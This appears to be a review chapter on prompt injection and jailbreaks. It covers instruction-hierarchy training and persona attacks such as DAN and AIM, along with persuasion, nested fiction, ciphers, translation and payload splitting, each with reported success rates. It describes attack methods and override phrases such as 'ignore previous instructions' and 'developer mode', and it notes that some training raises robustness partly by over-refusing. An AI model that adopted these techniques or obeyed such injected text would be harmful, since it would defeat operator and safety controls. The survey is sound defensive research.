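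*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) popularised the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program builds a query by pasting in whatever a user types as a username, an attacker can type SQL instead, and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the query and the username separately, so the database never treats the username as a command.

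Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted the instruction and the input as separate parameters, but attackers could still inject instructions through the input. By April 2023 Willison thought that a real separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C likewise writes that current models do not enforce a security boundary inside a prompt.

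*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) tested short handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. In what the paper calls goal hijacking, the attacker tries to make the model print a chosen string instead of doing its task. When the string was a hateful sentence, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time on the most capable of five GPT-3 models, and between 13.8% and 30.5% of the time on the others. A model that is better at following instructions is probably also better at following the attacker's. A harmless string raised the most capable model's rate to 70%, so the content of the string made some difference.

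In prompt leaking, the attacker wants to see the system prompt. A plain request to print it succeeded 2.9% of the time, and presenting the request as an editing task raised the rate to 23.6%. According to *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), later researchers needed only five handwritten prompts to extract system prompts at rates above 60% on every model they tested.

### Is a jailbreak a prompt injection?

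Goodside's translator followed the wrong instructions, but it produced nothing that safety training should prevent. A jailbreak does obtain such content, and it can do so without overriding anyone's instructions. Writers have still used "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" in overlapping ways.

Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, describes once defining prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking as the kind of injection that breaks a company's terms of service, until an online conversation changed this view. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a report on a prompt-hacking competition, defines jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things through prompting. This would reverse the relation, making every successful injection a jailbreak. Hong and colleagues also use the word broadly, for any prompt intended to violate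 a model's safety constraints or its ranking of instructions.

Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, uses "prompt injection" only for attacks on applications that combine untrusted text with a developer's trusted prompt, and "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety measures built into the model. The table applies Schulhoff's earlier usage and Willison's to three cases.

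| Case | Jailbreaking as a kind of injection | Injection only where trusted and untrusted text mix |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets forbidden content from a chatbot | Injection, and also a jailbreak | Jailbreak if the rule comes from safety training; injection if it is in the system prompt |
| A user extracts a hidden system prompt | Injection, and also a jailbreak if the company's terms forbid it | Injection |
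| A web page gives orders to an assistant | Injection | Injection |

The broad usage of "prompt injection" is easy to apply, but it doesn't distinguish who is attacking whom. A user who extracts a system prompt is attacking the operator, which is direct injection. When the instructions come from a web page, the injection is indirect and the user is usually the victim. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may stop a request for a napalm recipe dressed up as a story, yet let through an email that tells an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. A filter that looks only for dangerous topics will miss the email because the same instruction would be acceptable if it came from the user.

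Willison's use of "injection" and "jailbreak" makes it hard to classify a message from a user who wants forbidden content. Willison acknowledges that many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt. The same message can therefore be an injection against one product and only a jailbreak against another, depending on where the operator put the rule, which the user usually can't see.

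*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) instead distinguishes jailbreaks from injections by how they are disguised. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, while an injection makes user input look like a system-level instruction. But one of the paper's examples of injection is an undisguised command to ignore all previous instructions.

Jailbreaking and injection are easier to distinguish if jailbreaking refers to the result and injection to the means. A message that tells the model to ignore its operator's rules and then asks for forbidden content is both. A request hidden in a cipher can be a jailbreak even if it doesn't override any instruction. Goodside's taunt was an injection but not a jailbreak.

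### Three ways to override the rules

An open command to ignore the rules is the simplest attack to write, and it is also easy for a detector to learn. Without a detector, models vary greatly in how well they resist it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations with rules in the system prompt and user requests that conflicted with them, such as a request to say a forbidden word. When the operator stated the rule simply and the user asked directly for what it forbade, the models broke the rule 21.7% of the time on average. The rate was 1.6% for GPT-5.4 and 66.9% for Qwen 3 235B, an open model.

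Strengthening the rule, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, cut the average to 6.8%. Adding a scripted refusal raised it to 15.0%, but the test then also counted a model as failing if it kept the rule without using the script. Many of the forbidden outputs were harmless, so these figures measure how well models obey their operators more than how readily they give dangerous answers.

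A second method makes part of the user's message look like a notice from the operator or the software. Templates that imitate system prompts or impersonate an authority were the leading cause of single-turn failures in Cisco's tests. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro found that a row of separator characters raised the success rate of goal hijacking from 43.6% to 58.6%, perhaps because it made the attack look like the start of a new section.

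*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests that such imitations work because a text's style has more influence than its label on how a model identifies its source. The experiments measured how strongly a model's internal representations marked text as coming from the user or from a tool. When the researchers put a whole conversation inside the markers for tool output, text written in a user's style still tended to register as the user's. Willison reports a related result for attacks that resembled text typical of a particular role, including the model's own reasoning about what its policy allows. Rewriting these attacks in a different style, with the same meaning, reduced their average success rate from 61% to 10%.

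The attacker can also steer how the answer begins. In 2023, Wei and colleagues used this method, which they called prefix injection, to get harmful answers to 22% of requests to GPT-4. More recently, Hong and colleagues found that steering of this kind got harmful answers to 4.5% of requests on models they reached through a provider's interface. The two studies used different requests and judges, but a decline would make sense because an attacker limited to one message can only ask for an agreeable opening, and developers can train a model to refuse that request along with the harmful one.

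### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI responded by training models to give instructions different weight depending on their source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compare earlier models to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. They rank the system message first, then the user's message, then text from tools such as a web search. A model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but should not obey a customer who tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar.

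Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to give the answer the whole request would have produced. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if that left nothing useful to do. They treated every instruction in a web page as conflicting, so the model learned to ignore them all.

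Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, without the training, worked much less well. The improvement on jailbreaks could mean that jailbreaks and injections share a cause. But the trained model also refused harmless prompts more often when they looked like jailbreaks, so it may have partly learned to recognise a suspicious style.

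OpenAI later added a level for developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set that the i-th source's instructions allow, starting with the most trusted source. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not

Each source can narrow the set of acceptable responses, but it can't allow a response that a more trusted source has ruled out. If the system message instructs the model to keep a PIN secret and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the system message overrides the user's instruction.

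This formula leaves out safety training because it isn't a message. If no system message forbids instructions for making a weapon, a user's request for them doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked message, so the ranking gives the model no reason to refuse. This limits the hierarchy's use against jailbreaks unless the operator also writes the safety rules into the system prompt. Guo and colleagues report that their training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy.

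Guo and colleagues train a model to follow simple rules that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. During training, a second model writes messages meant to make the first break a rule, and revises them based on which ones work. Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks because judging them requires another language model, and the model in training might learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

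The trained version of GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction 94.1% of the time across 16 tests, up from 84.1% before the training. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. It became slightly worse in ordinary use, where its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

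Some of the training tasks penalised needless refusals. When Guo and colleagues removed those tasks, average robustness rose slightly, to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score in safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A model can therefore score high on robustness partly because it refuses too much.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them revise their attempts. These testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When the trained model also checked its own answers for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) proposes expressing such results as the effort an attacker needs, which is about 1/p tries if each try succeeds with probability p. Training reduced the testers' success rate per try from 1.5% to 0.4%, or from one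 success in about 67 tries to one in 250, and adding the check reduced it to one in 500.

### What the training leaves open

An attacker with enough tries still gets through. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against their finished defender, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily, although the answer check slowed the rise. In 2025 Willison discussed *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers from several AI companies and universities attacked 12 published defences. One was StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for data. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 62% of the time, and automated attacks adapted to it succeeded every time. That October, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

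In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models followed system rules over conflicting user requests (direct injection) 84.6% of the time, but kept to the user's task over instructions in tool output (indirect injection) only 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in tool output, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4%. Grok 4.20 resisted 92.7% of direct injections but only 61.2% of indirect ones, so a model that resists direct injection well may still be vulnerable to indirect injection.

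Models resisted 80.3% of the injected instructions that tried to make them disclose information, but only 49.8% of those that tried to change the language, wording or format of the answer. Training may have focused on the more dangerous demands. But a model that switches languages because of text in a web page is still following instructions from that page.

Ranking instructions by source also makes the source labels a target. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged labels will give more weight to any text that carries one, so the software around the model has to label text correctly. The ChatInject attack exploits this trust by putting forged role markers in tool output.

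More recent work tries to extend the training to cases it missed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains five levels of priority, where published methods had stopped at three or four, and treats violations of the top levels as more serious. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) finds that existing training sets lack conflicts between two whole goals, and that current models handle such conflicts poorly. It adds 9,544 generated pairs of better and worse answers to help fill the gap. Goodside's first example was a conflict of this kind, since the prompt was to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to do something else.

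## Role-play, personas and persuasion

An attacker can also leave the operator's rules in place and ask the model to play a character who isn't bound by them. Role-play is usually harmless, and developers train models to go along when people ask them to act as job interviewers, historical figures or opponents in a game. But if a user asks the model to play a character with no rules and then asks that character a harmful question, the model must either drop the part and refuse, as its safety training favours, or stay in character and answer. Wei and colleagues called this conflict between following instructions and being safe "competing objectives".

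Playing a character also changes which words the model is likely to produce next. Someone who boasts of ignoring rules seldom goes on to apologize and refuse, so staying in character probably makes a refusal less likely, much as the agreeable opening does in prefix injection.

### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

The best-known persona is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which ChatGPT users shared and revised from the winter of 2022–23 onwards. In a typical version, the user names the character and says it has broken free of the usual limits on AI, including OpenAI's content policy. The user then lists things DAN can do and ChatGPT can't, such as browsing the internet or presenting unverified information. The user also forbids refusals and promises to point out any break in character so that the model can resume the role. In some versions, DAN starts with a number of points and loses some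 for each refusal. The points have no effect on the model itself, but they add another instruction that a refusal would break.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how such prompts spread and how well they worked. They collected 15,140 prompts of every kind, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' tags. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

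Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, nearly four in five did so only once. But 28 accounts continued sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreaks until August 2023, after which the websites became the main source.

The researchers compared each pair of prompts character by character and used an algorithm to sort them into 131 clusters, which the paper calls communities. Only 11 contained nine or more prompts. The earliest and most widespread of these contained the original DAN and its close variants. Prompts in the "Advanced" cluster added a command to ignore earlier instructions, a claim that a developer mode was switched on, and a demand to make up an answer where the model had none. In other clusters, users asked for a normal reply followed by its opposite, for profanity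 in every sentence, or for answers from inside a fictional world. The large clusters circulated for 208 days on average and the small ones for 42, perhaps because users kept sharing the prompts that worked.

Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each large cluster and combined them with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of botnets would not count if the question asked how to build one. The average success rate was 68.5% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the best prompt succeeded almost every time.

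Those averages overstate the effect of the prompts, because the restricted topics included legal advice, financial advice and political lobbying. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 already answered 41.0% of the questions and GPT-4 answered 44.2%. On lobbying, the jailbreaks lowered GPT-3.5's answer rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. The effect is clearer on the six topics where GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 15% of questions without a jailbreak: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy. On these, the jailbreaks raised the average answer rate from about 9% to 60%.

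### How long the forum prompts lasted

Five prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them stayed online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for that whole time. Shen and colleagues tested whether the prompts kept working by running them on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version.

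In November, the model still answered 41.6% of the plain questions, so it had not become stricter in general, but adding a jailbreak now made an answer less likely. When the researchers attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as a simple sum, the November version refused those too. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, and the refusals suggest that it responded to the wording of the jailbreak rather than to the question. The safeguard also recognized only a narrow range of wording. After the researchers reworded the prompts or introduced typing errors, the average success rate recovered to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method.

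Luo and Han later tested three of the famous personas on six models. In Developer Mode, the user pretends to have switched on a special testing mode. AIM is an amoral adviser supposedly created by Niccolò Machiavelli. The table shows the percentage of goals for which at least one of five attempts succeeded.

| Model | Plain request | Developer Mode | DAN | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 99 | 95 | 100 |
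| Llama 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama 3 | 16 | 59 | 57 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 64 | 33 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The AIM persona worked on every goal with Vicuna, but on GPT-3.5 it cut the success rate from 46% to 2%. The Developer Mode persona still raised the rate on GPT-3.5. Such a large difference between the two personas suggests that OpenAI had addressed AIM specifically.

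*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) also tested DAN, trying to make custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a purpose) misuse their tools. DAN never succeeded, and neither did a prompt that simulates a virtual AI, while a request written in hexadecimal code succeeded 75.8% of the time. Expert attackers still sometimes use role-play. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used techniques that included role-play, prompt injection and adversarial suffixes.

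### Automated personas

An attacker can invent a new character after a developer trains a model to refuse DAN. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) estimates that creating one successful persona attack by hand takes between one and four hours, so it uses GPT-4 for most of the work. The attacker starts with a category of harm, such as disinformation, and an instruction within it. GPT-4 then proposes personas that would comply, such as an aggressive propagandist, and writes prompts that tell the target model to adopt them.

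The team did this for 43 categories, with five personas per category, three prompts per persona and three answers per prompt, which gave 1,935 answers from each target model. A GPT-4 judge rated 42.5% of GPT-4's answers harmful, compared with 0.2% without a persona. The rate rose from 1.4% to 61.0% on Claude 2 and from 0.2% to 35.9% on Vicuna. These figures are probably too low, because the judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a sample the researchers labelled themselves.

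It is less clear that the experiment measured jailbreaking. Some of the instructions are innocuous, such as a request to describe the roles of men and women in society. GPT-4 had no reason to refuse these, so the low rate without a persona partly reflects harmless answers rather than refusals. The harm came from the persona, and the method worked best when a character only had to voice an opinion, reaching a rate of 96.3% for promoting xenophobia. The team put the personas in the system prompts of GPT-4 and Vicuna, which a single-turn attacker can't change. Only Claude 2 received them as user text. In categories where automation did poorly, a person who edited each stage could still get detailed instructions, such as how to make methamphetamine.

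A later paper, *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), evolves persona prompts with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful candidates. The evolved personas lowered refusal rates on several models and made other attacks more effective when combined with them. However, in *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025), Mustafa, Ye and colleagues class Shah and colleagues' method as expert impersonation and report that most recent models refuse such prompts outright, though they base this on examples they tried rather than a large test. Small models seem to remain easier targets, judging by ABJAttack's success with character descriptions on Qwen3 8B.

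### Nested fiction

An attacker can also ask the model for a story instead of giving it a new character. *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) asks for stories inside stories, in which characters invent further scenes with characters of their own and the harmful material emerges from their discussions. The idea came from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65% of participants followed an experimenter's instructions to give another person what appeared to be dangerous electric shocks. Li and colleagues argue that layers of fiction similarly distance the model from what it is producing. A simpler explanation is that the model treats the whole task as creative writing, which it has learned to help with. In their tests on Llama 2, combining a fictional scene with nested layers worked better than using either alone. With too many layers, the model's output sometimes drifted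 from the attacker's goal.

The paper's percentages are average harmfulness scores, not success rates. The judge appears to have rated each answer from 1 to 5 and expressed the score as a percentage, so a complete refusal scores 20%. DeepInception scored 41.6% on GPT-4 and 46.4% on GPT-4o, or about 2.1 and 2.3 out of 5. PAIR scored 20.0% on GPT-4, the same as if the model had refused every request. A short reminder to behave responsibly, added to the prompt as a defence, lowered DeepInception's scores to 21.6% and 20.8%, respectively.

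On a second set of requests, DeepInception scored between 21.6% and 22.8% on all five models tested, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. Its score on GPT-3.5 fell from 55.6% on the first set to 22.2% on the second, so the attack depended heavily on what the researchers asked for, and the low scores on Llama 3 don't show that Llama 3 was especially resistant. Automated follow-up questions raised the score on GPT-4o to 57.4%, but they make it a multi-turn attack.

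The closest comparison on newer models is ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in another task, sometimes a story. Luo and Han found that, with 80 queries per goal, it succeeded on 87% of goals on GPT-4o, compared with 11% for plain requests. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 12% and 9%. Framing a request as a different type of document can also succeed against an otherwise resistant model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and half of them never worked. The average success rate was 9.13%, but an attack that presents the request as material for a report succeeded 51.1% of the time.

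### Persuasion

A persuasive prompt gives the model a reason to help rather than a character to play, and it need not contain a story. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, listed 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication and marketing. Some are honest, such as logical argument or citing an authority, and others are deceptive, such as lying about one's identity. The researchers trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite any harmful request using a chosen technique.

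In a first experiment, the researchers applied all 40 techniques to 42 requests, with 20 versions of each, and sent the resulting 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5, which refused all 42 requests when asked plainly. Logical argument and appeals to authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% for some types of harm, while threats generally did poorly. The best technique depended on the topic. An appeal to negative emotions worked better than logic for political campaigning, but logic worked better for unqualified legal advice. A developer therefore could not solve the problem by training against one or two techniques.

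The paper's headline result comes from a second experiment with 50 requests. The team retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had worked, then tried the techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until one succeeded. With up to ten passes through the list, or 400 prompts per request, this obtained harmful answers to 92% of requests from Llama 2, 94% from GPT-3.5 and 92% from GPT-4. Three passes obtained answers to 68%, 86% and 88% respectively, and to none from two early Claude models. GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to its better understanding of the arguments.

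Newer models resist persuasion to very different degrees. Luo and Han measured a 41% success rate on GPT-4o with 80 queries per goal, but only 3% on Claude Sonnet 4, less than the 9% for plain requests. Franco (2026) put 7,826 harmful requests to three later Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. The table compares a single persuasive rewriting with TAP's automated search and with six fixed disguises, one of them a DAN-style role-play.

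| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewriting | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, including role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

On Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, one persuasive message worked almost as often as an entire search. Fable 5 was about 18 times more resistant, and its tendency to return no answer does not explain the whole gap. Among the prompts each model answered, persuasion succeeded 0.69% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.50% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. Franco considers the direction of the change better established than its size. The tests left out the output filters and monitoring that a finished product might have.

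Some of the successful answers began like refusals. One opened with an objection that the request described emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as warning signs. Franco counts this as a jailbreak because the user still gets the requested information. That is reasonable when the list works equally well as a manual for manipulation, though a counsellor might want the same answer.

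### Persona, fiction and false claim

Researchers group these attacks in different ways. Mustafa and colleagues classify both DAN and the persuasive prompts of Zeng and colleagues as fictional role-play. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) separates impersonation, persuasion and privilege escalation, in which the attacker pretends to have special access. Personas, fictional settings and false claims are easier to distinguish by what each is about. A persona is an instruction about who the model should be. A fictional setting places the answer in an invented world. A false claim is about the user or the real circumstances, such as a profession or a permission.

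They also differ in whether accepting the statement would justify answering. Telling a model that it is DAN gives nobody a better reason to have the answer. Calling something a story may be accurate, but a working recipe spoken by a character works just as well outside the story. A claim about the user can change what the right answer is, because some people have good reasons to ask for sensitive information, but the model usually can't check the claim.

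A novelist might ask a model for a scene in which a chemist poisons a rival. The request involves fiction but no persona, and the user really is a novelist. A good scene needs the character's nerves, the setting and perhaps the name of a poison, but not a dose and a method of preparation that a reader could follow. The model can therefore help without knowing whether the user is honest, if it judges the details by what they would let someone do outside the story. An attacker posing as an author typically asks for more than the scene needs. Mustafa and colleagues tested such an attack, in which the supposed author requests detailed technical guidance to make a character believable.

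Violence and gore were among Fable 5.1's weak spots in Franco's tests, with TAP and persuasion together succeeding 27.6% of the time. Franco gives a novelist writing a violent scene as an example of the framing that worked. Some of those answers may have been scenes that a real novelist could reasonably have asked for, in which case the judge may have been wrong to count them as successful jailbreaks.

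False claims to be a security tester are harder to handle, and real attackers make them. The message contains no persona or story, and the user openly wants something that works on a real computer. An authorised tester might send the same message and need the same answer, so the model cannot tell the two apart from the text. Believing every such claim would help intruders, while rejecting them all would make the model of little use to testers. The operator can reduce the problem by checking users' identities and telling the model whom to trust.

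Models have responded differently to false claims of authorisation. Franco describes Opus 4.8 accepting that a request came from authorised testers and then complying. A single persuasive rewriting of a cybersecurity request succeeded 7.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, 1.2% on Fable 5.1 and never on Fable 5. The rewritings used many kinds of argument, so these rates don't measure the effect of the false claim alone.

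Many attacks combine these techniques. The "grandma exploit", which spread on Reddit, had ChatGPT play the user's late grandmother and recite dangerous instructions to comfort the user. Zeng and colleagues classify it as an emotional appeal, but it also uses a persona and, presumably, a false claim about the grandmother.

### What the prompts look like

The forum prompts are recognisable by their length and wording. They averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and the "Advanced" cluster averaged 934. Expressions such as "developer mode", "always" and "never" recur, and many prompts include explicit statements that the answers may be illegal or unethical. They also contain long passages about rules, because the user has to explain which ones the character ignores. The extra length does not clearly help, as Shen and colleagues found only a weak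 correlation between length and success (0.156), which could be due to chance.

These features make famous prompts easy to recognise, but harmless role-play shares some of them. Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning and found that most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. A detector that reacts to role-play in general would therefore flag many harmless users. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that the internal representations of several families of attack in Llama 3.1 8B partly overlapped with those of harmless prompts.

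The later methods keep less of this style. Automated personas are worded differently each time, although the user still has to tell the model whom to play. DeepInception reuses one template, which a filter could learn to recognize, but its output is a story, which can disguise harmful content. When Li and colleagues tested the answers it obtained from GPT-4, OpenAI's moderation tool rated all of them safe, and Llama Guard rated 96.9% safe.

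Persuasive prompts have almost none of the usual signs of a jailbreak. They are fluent, follow no fixed template and need not mention rules. Zeng and colleagues did not test them against filters that look for improbable text, because the prompts read like normal English. A detector has only the request and the reason given for it to work with, and has to check whether the two fit together.

Recognising jailbreak attempts is difficult even for a strong model. In an earlier version of *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), GPT-5 read the user's side of 91 jailbreak attempts from multi-turn conversations and recognised 60 of them. When given a list of known techniques, including impersonation and persuasion, it recognised 71. It missed the same 18 attempts with and without the list.

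## Instructions hidden by encoding, translation or style

Obfuscation rewrites a harmful request in a form the model can still understand, whereas a persuasive prompt states the request openly and argues for it. The attacker needs a form that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover. Wei and colleagues called this gap mismatched generalisation.

Disguises differ in how much of the text they alter. An attacker can change individual letters, for example with Morse code, or translate the whole prompt. Between these extremes, the attacker can replace a sensitive word with a synonym or break it into fragments. In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a survey of 43 jailbreak methods, Zhou, Sun and Meng put translations, ciphers and pictures made of characters in the same class because all of them exploit gaps in the training data.

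### Five kinds of disguise

Ciphers and encodings replace the characters of a request by a fixed rule. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) told the model that it was an expert in a cipher, explained the rule and gave it three harmful answers in the cipher as examples. They sent the request in the cipher and decoded the reply with a simple program. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 72.1% of the time, and GPT-3.5 23.7%, when English requests were written in ASCII codes (the numbers that computers use for letters). Both figures are averages over 11 subject areas.

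The cipher itself may not explain most of the attack's success. In one variant, Yuan and colleagues told GPT-4 that the conversation was in a "Cipher Code" but wrote everything in ordinary English. On requests about crime, 70.9% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 55.3% to 73.4% for the real ciphers that GPT-4 could use. With the harmful examples but no cipher story, only 1.0% were unsafe. The attack also relied on the system prompt, which a single-turn attacker usually can't change.

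Developers can block a particular encoding quickly. Wei and colleagues had a 34% success rate with Base64 on GPT-4. Later in 2023, another team tried Base64 on a June version of the model with 520 requests, and the model refused 99.6% of them. The teams used different requests, so it is uncertain how far the success rate fell. Wei and colleagues also found that Base64 worked far better when the model had to answer in Base64 too, as one would expect if alignment is shallow.

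ASCII art, or pictures made of characters, disguises only part of the request. In *ArtPrompt* (2024), the attacker uses keyboard symbols to draw the words most likely to trigger a refusal and leaves the rest of the sentence readable. Models are bad at recognising such pictures, which helps the dangerous word escape notice, but they can often guess it from the context. They can also guess wrong, as in a test by Hong and colleagues where the small model Yi 1.5 6B misread the hidden word in a request related to bullying and gave harmless advice about supporting a child.

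Translating a request takes no special skill. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), which also tested Base64 on the June version of GPT-4, used Google Translate to put the same 520 requests into 12 languages and to translate the answers back into English. Some of the languages were low-resource, meaning that they have little digital text for a model to learn from. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1.0% of the requests in English, 43.1% in Scots Gaelic and 53.1% in Zulu.

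The paper's headline figure, 79%, is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages. By the same measure, the rate was 21.9% for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 11.0% for the high-resource group. GPT-4 also misunderstood many translated requests, in one case taking "script", meaning a computer program, for the script of a play. The harmful answers were less detailed than those obtained in English with the AIM persona.

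Program code can hide a request and give the model a familiar task. *CodeChameleon* (2024) encrypts the request and asks the model to decrypt and complete it as a programming exercise. In Hong and colleagues' tests of models without filters, it was the most successful attack on both Claude Sonnet 4 (68%) and GPT-4.1 (94%). The other 15 black-box attacks averaged about 7% on Claude Sonnet 4.

An attacker can also split a request into harmless-looking parts within one prompt and have the model join them. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* credits this method, called payload splitting, to Kang and colleagues (2023). In their example, ChatGPT refused to write an abusive tweet about conference reviewers, but complied when given the request as two pieces of text to combine. The split prompt also described a fictional model with no filtering, so splitting was not the only change. *The Structural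 Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) extends the term to multi-turn attacks that spread the parts over several messages.

The table gives the results, in per cent, for seven such attacks in Hong and colleagues' tests without defences. The hosted models are the six that the researchers used through a provider's interface. "Suppressed" refers to harmful answers that a model gave only to the plain request.

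| Disguise | Attack | Hosted: ASR | Hosted: suppressed | Open: ASR | Open: suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain request | 10.3 | – | 36.0 | – |
| Reversed text | FlipAttack | 33.8 | 3.8 | 53.0 | 20.4 |
| Character pictures | ArtPrompt | 17.7 | 6.7 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Spanish and French | MultilingualJailbreak | 9.0 | 5.0 | 18.4 | 27.3 |
| Program code | CodeChameleon | 56.3 | 1.7 | 46.2 | 21.1 |
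| Program code | CodeAttack | 39.2 | 6.3 | 38.4 | 26.2 |
| Split request | DRA | 43.8 | 2.7 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| Split request | DrAttack | 17.2 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 25.8 |

The kind of disguise alone does not reliably predict whether an attack succeeds. DRA and DrAttack both have the model reassemble a request from parts, but DRA succeeded more than twice as often on the hosted models. The translation attack did slightly worse than asking directly. It used Spanish and French, which have plenty of training text, so the result shows little about how these models would respond to Zulu, which has much less.

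### The capability window

A disguise works only if the model can decode the request and then fails to refuse it. Suppose that a model decodes a share d of the disguised requests and refuses a share r of those it decodes. The attack then succeeds on a share d(1 − r) of them. Three invented models show how this can play out:

| | Decoded (d) | Refused once decoded (r) | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
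| Weak model | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Middling model | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Strong model | 100% | 95% | 5% |

The weak model cannot read most of the messages. The mid-level one reads them but seldom recognises the harm, and the strong one usually does both. An attack therefore works well within a range of ability, its capability window. If an attack has a low success rate against a model, we cannot tell from that rate alone whether the model is below the window or above it.

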